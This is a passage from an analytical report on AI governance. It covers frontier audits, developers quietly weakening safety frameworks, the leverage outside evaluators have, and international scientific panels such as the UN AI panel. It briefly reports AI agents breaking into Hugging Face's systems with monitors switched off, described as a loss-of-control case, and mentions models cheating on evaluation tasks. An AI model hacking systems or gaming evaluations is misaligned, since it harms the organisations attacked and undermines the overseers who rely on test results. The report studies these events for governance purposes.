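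Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance for judging how thorough such audits are. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. The next level gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. Only the highest can rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor hired by the end of December will therefore have to trust much of what the company says. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, which is a risk here because the companies hire their own auditors.

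### Promises that change quietly

An outside evaluator often has no rules to apply except those in the developer's own safety framework. If the developer loosens the framework without telling anyone, the evaluator may unknowingly judge the developer by the weaker version. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies' announcements leave out such changes.

He collected 43 published versions of frameworks from 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. For each commitment in the older version, he looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or removed it. He also recorded new commitments. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or what happens after a bad test. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's account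 of the revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Companies had published such an account for eight of the pairs:

| What the account told readers | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What changed and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the commitment or general type of commitment affected | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% (252 of 392 changes) combines the last two rows. If a general description counts as adequate, the figure is 30%. The calculation excludes xAI's four revisions in the sample because xAI published no account of any of them.

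Companies' accounts also failed to fully identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 new commitments also count as changes, that share falls to 48%.

Some of the changes affected evaluators directly. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a clause that left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and its list of 12 changes did not include this one.

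The study's main weakness is the coding. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did much of the first pass and all of the independent checks, even though Anthropic's frameworks were in the sample. Zhu decided the disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the texts independently. When two more Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they often disagreed with him about whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly. They agreed with him much more about which changes it had left out entirely, so the 30% figure is probably the more reliable.

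Stelling and colleagues had scored what each framework promised at a single point in time, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the gap without new science. Many frameworks said only that the company "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and an evaluator can't show that a company broke a promise worded that way.

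The scores measure documents, though, and companies can behave better or worse than their documents. Two months after the study appeared, the highest-rated company withdrew its commitment to pause, while OpenAI did pause. Neither study shows that developers ignored a particular evaluator, and some of the weakened commitments may have been sensible corrections after a test proved not to work. The studies do show that when a company ignores a finding, outsiders often have little basis for objecting, because the company never clearly promised to act on it.

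### What gives an evaluator leverage

Evaluators without legal power can still affect what a developer stands to gain or lose. They have five main ways to do this, and some are much better suited to expensive decisions than others.

*Useful free expertise* works well for repairs. METR found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring that the company would have wanted to close even if the findings had stayed private. OpenAI's costs after July show how valuable an early warning can be. But evaluators lose this leverage when following their advice would cost more than the problem it would prevent. In the example of the $500 million accident, a company would welcome a tester's discovery of the flaw but decline her suggestion to wait a month.

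Concern for their reputation can lead developers to fix problems, add safeguards and sometimes give evaluators better access, as when OpenAI gave investigators more transcripts. This pressure depends on the evaluator's freedom to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information, so they can often limit embarrassment. A poor result may also do a developer little harm if competitors have similar problems. GAO bypassed the safeguards of all four platforms it tested, which gave customers little reason to switch between them.

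*Customers* could have more effect, because a hospital or bank can refuse to buy an unaudited model. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules and to require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. If insurers charged more for weak safeguards, an evaluator's findings could raise a developer's premiums. Pressure from customers and insurers could plausibly change safeguards and delay sales to a particular industry. It is much less likely to stop a launch to the general public, since most chatbot users will never ask for an audit report.

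*Liability* raises L in the formula because the company has to pay for more of the harm it causes to others. A written warning could have an especially strong effect, since an injured person's lawyers could use it to argue that the company knew about the danger. That risk might lead a cautious board to delay a release, but it also gives the company a reason not to commission the warning, or to let its lawyers control who sees it. Legal protection for honest audits would reduce this problem, although a company could then use a lenient audit to avoid liability.

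*The threat of regulation* has worked best at getting developers to delay releases. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 when the White House asked, two weeks after the government had used export controls against Anthropic. But only the government can carry out the threat, so an evaluator can use it only if officials might act on her findings. CAISI had little part in either decision. UK AISI can reach its own ministers more easily, but they have no frontier-AI law to enforce, and Britain has less power over American companies.

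None of these has clearly led a developer to abandon a model because of an outside evaluator's finding. The cancellations and long pauses of 2026 followed internal tests and accidents. This record may understate what evaluators could do, because they rarely had early enough access to models or an agreed way to reach the people who could stop a launch. The embedded assessments promised in September could provide a fairer test. For example, an evaluator might find a serious problem a few weeks before a release and take it to the board. If the company published the date of her report and its launch plans from the day before the report, outsiders could see whether she had changed anything.

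## International scientific reports and the governments that read them

Evaluators inside a company learn about that company's models, but governments that want to agree on rules need an account they all accept of what the research as a whole supports. International scientific assessments try to provide one by having experts review the existing research and state how certain each conclusion is. The experts rarely have power over anyone, so their influence depends largely on whether governments took enough part in the work to find it hard to disown.

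### How the climate panel writes a report

Most proposals for AI borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes its procedure:

1. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau, also made up of experts, chooses the authors by expertise, region, gender and discipline.
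2. The authors divide into working groups on the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it.
3. Each group assesses the research and reaches its conclusions by discussion, without voting. Where doubt remains, the authors express it in standard terms tied to probabilities.
4. Outside reviewers comment on several drafts.
5. Government delegates edit the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto changes that do not reflect the evidence.

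One recent assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, 2023). The process usually takes five to seven years (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024).

The line-by-line approval lets governments bargain over the wording, and in return they can't easily reject the result later. Negotiators at the UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen an approved summary, which gives it what Bommasani, quoting earlier research, calls a "perceived binding force". An oil-exporting country will struggle to dismiss a sentence as foreign science if its own delegates approved it. Joint funding of the Health Effects Institute puts carmakers in a similar position.

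Suppose a draft summary says that heavier rainfall in some region is "very likely", which on the IPCC's scale means a probability of at least 90%. A delegation asks for "likely", which means at least 66%. If the underlying chapter supports 90%, the scientists can refuse. But the delegation could also ask for an extra sentence about uncertainty, or for the summary to drop an example that embarrasses its main industry. Either change would weaken the summary without making it false.

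Pouget and colleagues report that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. According to Bommasani, experts agree most easily on expected outcomes with numbers attached, so seeking consensus can lead them to leave out or play down extreme possibilities, even if every delegate acts in good faith. This would matter a great deal for AI, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

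Approving a summary commits a government to its findings but not to any policy. The IPCC describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and a government can approve every line and still keep building coal-fired power stations.

### Two AI reports that governments do not approve

Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, as chair. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, an advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Members can comment and dissent, but the chair has full editorial control. In 2024 the Irish representative objected that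 the interim version's tone was "excessively negative". The report included this objection and did not need Irish approval to be published.

The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out between them, one on new capabilities and one on technical safeguards. The report covers only the risks of general-purpose AI. It describes ways to reduce those risks and how well they work, but does not recommend policies. A government that opposes licensing can therefore accept the evidence without appearing to accept licensing. The drawback is that governments have no recommendations to answer, so requiring them to respond or measuring how many recommendations they accept would mean little here.

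The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit. Under the General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 experts must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, summarising research on AI's opportunities as well as its risks and impacts. They can also add short thematic briefs. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

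| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A bureau of experts chooses authors from nominees | The British government appointed the chair, who leads the writers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Evidence | Mainly peer-reviewed research | Published sources that the authors judge to be good, peer-reviewed or not | Existing research |
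| Governments' part in the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | Comment and dissent | No approval; the co-chairs hear the Assembly's views up to twice a year |
| Recommends policy? | No | No | No |
| Pace | A report every five to seven years | Roughly one a year, with shorter updates | One a year, with thematic briefs |

Governments still shaped what the UN panel may study. The UN's June draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), said that the resolution concerned non-military AI. By 17 July, the text had extended that limit to the panel's activities, and the final version kept the change. The panel therefore has no mandate to assess autonomous weapons, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to ban.

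### How independent the UN panel is

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States forced a recorded vote on the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list of appointees by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained, partly over the Russian nominee, who it said helped to manage a state-owned bank. The list included two nominees from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

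The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented the developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the resolution did not say how the panel should set its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such rules.

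The panel's independence depends on its ties to companies as well as to governments. Oweke writes that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. The resolution also provides no new money for the panel's secretariat and encourages donations from states and the private sector, though donors must make them public. A company could therefore help fund a panel that assesses its products. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. A week after the panel's first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report still left open how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

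### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published two main documents by December 2026. The first, its *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July to inform the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The report covers seven areas, from economics to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI but may find it too late to act once the evidence is clear. The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

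About two weeks later, Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. The panel made the attack the subject of its first thematic brief, released unedited on 21 September while world leaders were in New York. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the attack combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents.

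The panel's announcement also says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which is a stronger claim than this incident supports. OpenAI had left its existing monitors switched off during the tests, and the panel itself says the default interpretation is that basic security was neglected. Government delegates with a right to edit the text would probably have removed the word "unravelling". They might also have removed the better-supported warning about training methods.

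### Citation and influence

Guterres endorsed the brief on the day it appeared. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The declaration is weak evidence of the brief's influence, because 22 governments are unlikely to have drafted and agreed on a text within a day. The panel may have shared its conclusions early, or the scientists and the diplomats may have reacted to the same attack.

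The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents also seem to have done more than the panel's reports to bring about the summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in November. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the summit arose from concern about AI models that had hacked into websites. He added that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 a year earlier. The summit was not meant to negotiate formal rules. It ended with Guterres calling on governments to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

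The Safety Report may have affected how people argue more than what governments decide. Bommasani notes that it records a broad consensus on judging open models by their "marginal" risk, meaning the risk they add to what people already face. Anthropic defended Fable on similar grounds in June. But Fable was a closed model, so the report's consensus on open models could not settle that dispute.

People can also bring ideas from one expert body to another without citing a report. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, is one of the UN panel's two co-chairs, and led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. An idea that appears in both the Safety Report and the code may have reached the code through him, through other drafters, or through research they all read. Because his roles overlap, governments should not treat agreement between the two international reports as independent confirmation.

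In October, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed a letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with hacking skills and keep a register of incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Neither assessment would recommend such a body. Scientists are entitled to campaign in their own names, and doing so keeps their policy preferences out of the reports. However, a government that dislikes the letter may trust the reports less.

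There is little public evidence that either report changed a law, official guidance or a negotiated text. A clearer case could come from the second Global Dialogue, planned for New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. If they publish a draft before the panel presents its next report, outsiders can compare the draft with the final text to see what changed. But governments do not have to respond to the panel, and the Dialogue lasts two days at most. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, can send a formal warning to a regulator with power to act.

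### The network of safety institutes

Governments can also build agreement by running the same tests. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members included UK AISI and the American institute that later became CAISI. In December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the American institute had.

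Members have run joint tests of models in several languages and of AI agents. These exercises partly test the institutes' own methods. If two institutes run the same task on the same model and get different scores, the cause may be the translation, the computing budget or the way they count partial answers. Finding the cause makes later results easier to compare. Joint testing also lets a small institute learn methods that would have taken it years to develop.

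Little public evidence shows that the shared methods have changed a national decision. They also don't help an institute that can't get access to a model, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The network would have a much stronger claim to influence if a government restricted or approved a model based on another member's results, and said it trusted those results because both institutes used the same protocol.

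Pouget and colleagues saw the network as a logical host for future editions of the Safety Report, but worried about the network's institutional uncertainties. Another difficulty is that its members depend on their own governments.

### Proposals for a consensus body

In 2023, Ho and colleagues outlined a Commission on Frontier AI, which governments would set up to bring experts together and establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The main argument for it was that some risks may require international action before they materialise, which is hard when experts disagree about where the technology is heading.

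Ho and colleagues noted that a commission would have little research on advanced AI to assess, and that the field had no discipline as established as climate science to act as a buffer against political interests. A commission could hold workshops and publish research agendas to attract more work, but they doubted that a politically representative body could build consensus effectively. They suggested that less formal panels might better suit the pace of AI.

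A year later, Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would write a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved, and independent scientists at another institution would write an annual one on advanced AI alone. The paper warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, because it might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from governments' participation. The UN chose a process close to the one the paper had warned against. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which working groups would publish twice a year and an advisory council could review the annual report. The final resolution allows short reports but does not create an advisory council.

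Bommasani argues that these bodies summarise evidence, but that no established process helps AI scientists form a consensus where none exists. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, to provide one. It could start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers' views before and after the conference.

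He expects some researchers to object that policy is outside the conference's scope. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy, and that he would limit the process to questions that depend on scientific expertise. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure something.

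The second reply is convincing for narrow questions. For instance, a few hundred specialists could plausibly agree on how to score attempts in which a model cheats, the choice that made METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol so uncertain. Such an agreement might have legal force in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the "state of the art". The conference is less suited to settling how dangerous AI is, because many of its participants work for AI companies and it depends heavily on the industry's money. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but they would have to be much stricter than those for reviewing papers. Governments would also have no part in the process, so they would not be committed to the outcome.

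### Speed, company data and politics

At the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about sixfold in one year and about 7,000-fold in five. The trend probably won't hold for five years, but an AI assessment on the IPCC's schedule would still be out of date long before governments approved it.

Shorter reports solve much of this problem. The UN panel's brief came out 26 days after the outside investigators published their account of the Hugging Face attack. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, so the panel should date them clearly and correct them when better evidence arrives. Narrower questions also take less time to answer and give governments less to dispute. But a narrow report on extreme risks can lose its audience, because many developing countries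 care more about access to AI. China urged the UN panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

Neither remedy gives scientists the data that companies keep private. The Safety Report has no way to use proprietary or classified information, and the UN panel's mandate is to analyse existing research. The panel's brief gives the same figures for the attack as the investigators invited by OpenAI, which limited what they could examine and publish. Independent authors who rely on such a source will have the same gaps in their evidence. Regulators could help. The EU AI Office can demand internal records and, if EU confidentiality rules allow, could give the panel combined results without company names.

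Independent authorship handles political conflict better than line-by-line approval does. The panel published a critical brief about an American company seven months after the United States had voted against its members. Under line-by-line approval, American delegates could have delayed or weakened the brief. The drawback is that they never accepted any of it, and most leading developers are American.

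Governments could try line-by-line approval on a text much shorter than a full report. At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Scientists could draft a few pages that define, for example, a serious AI incident and what a report of one should contain, and delegates could approve only those pages. Governments would then find it harder to dispute what counts as an incident when the next one happens, and the scientists could publish their analysis of it without government approval.
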